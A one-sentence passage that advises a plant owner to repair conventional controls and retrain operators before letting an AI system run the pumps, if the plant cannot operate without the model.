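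If the plant passes every test except running without the model, the owner should repair the conventional controls and retrain the operators before letting the AI run the pumps.
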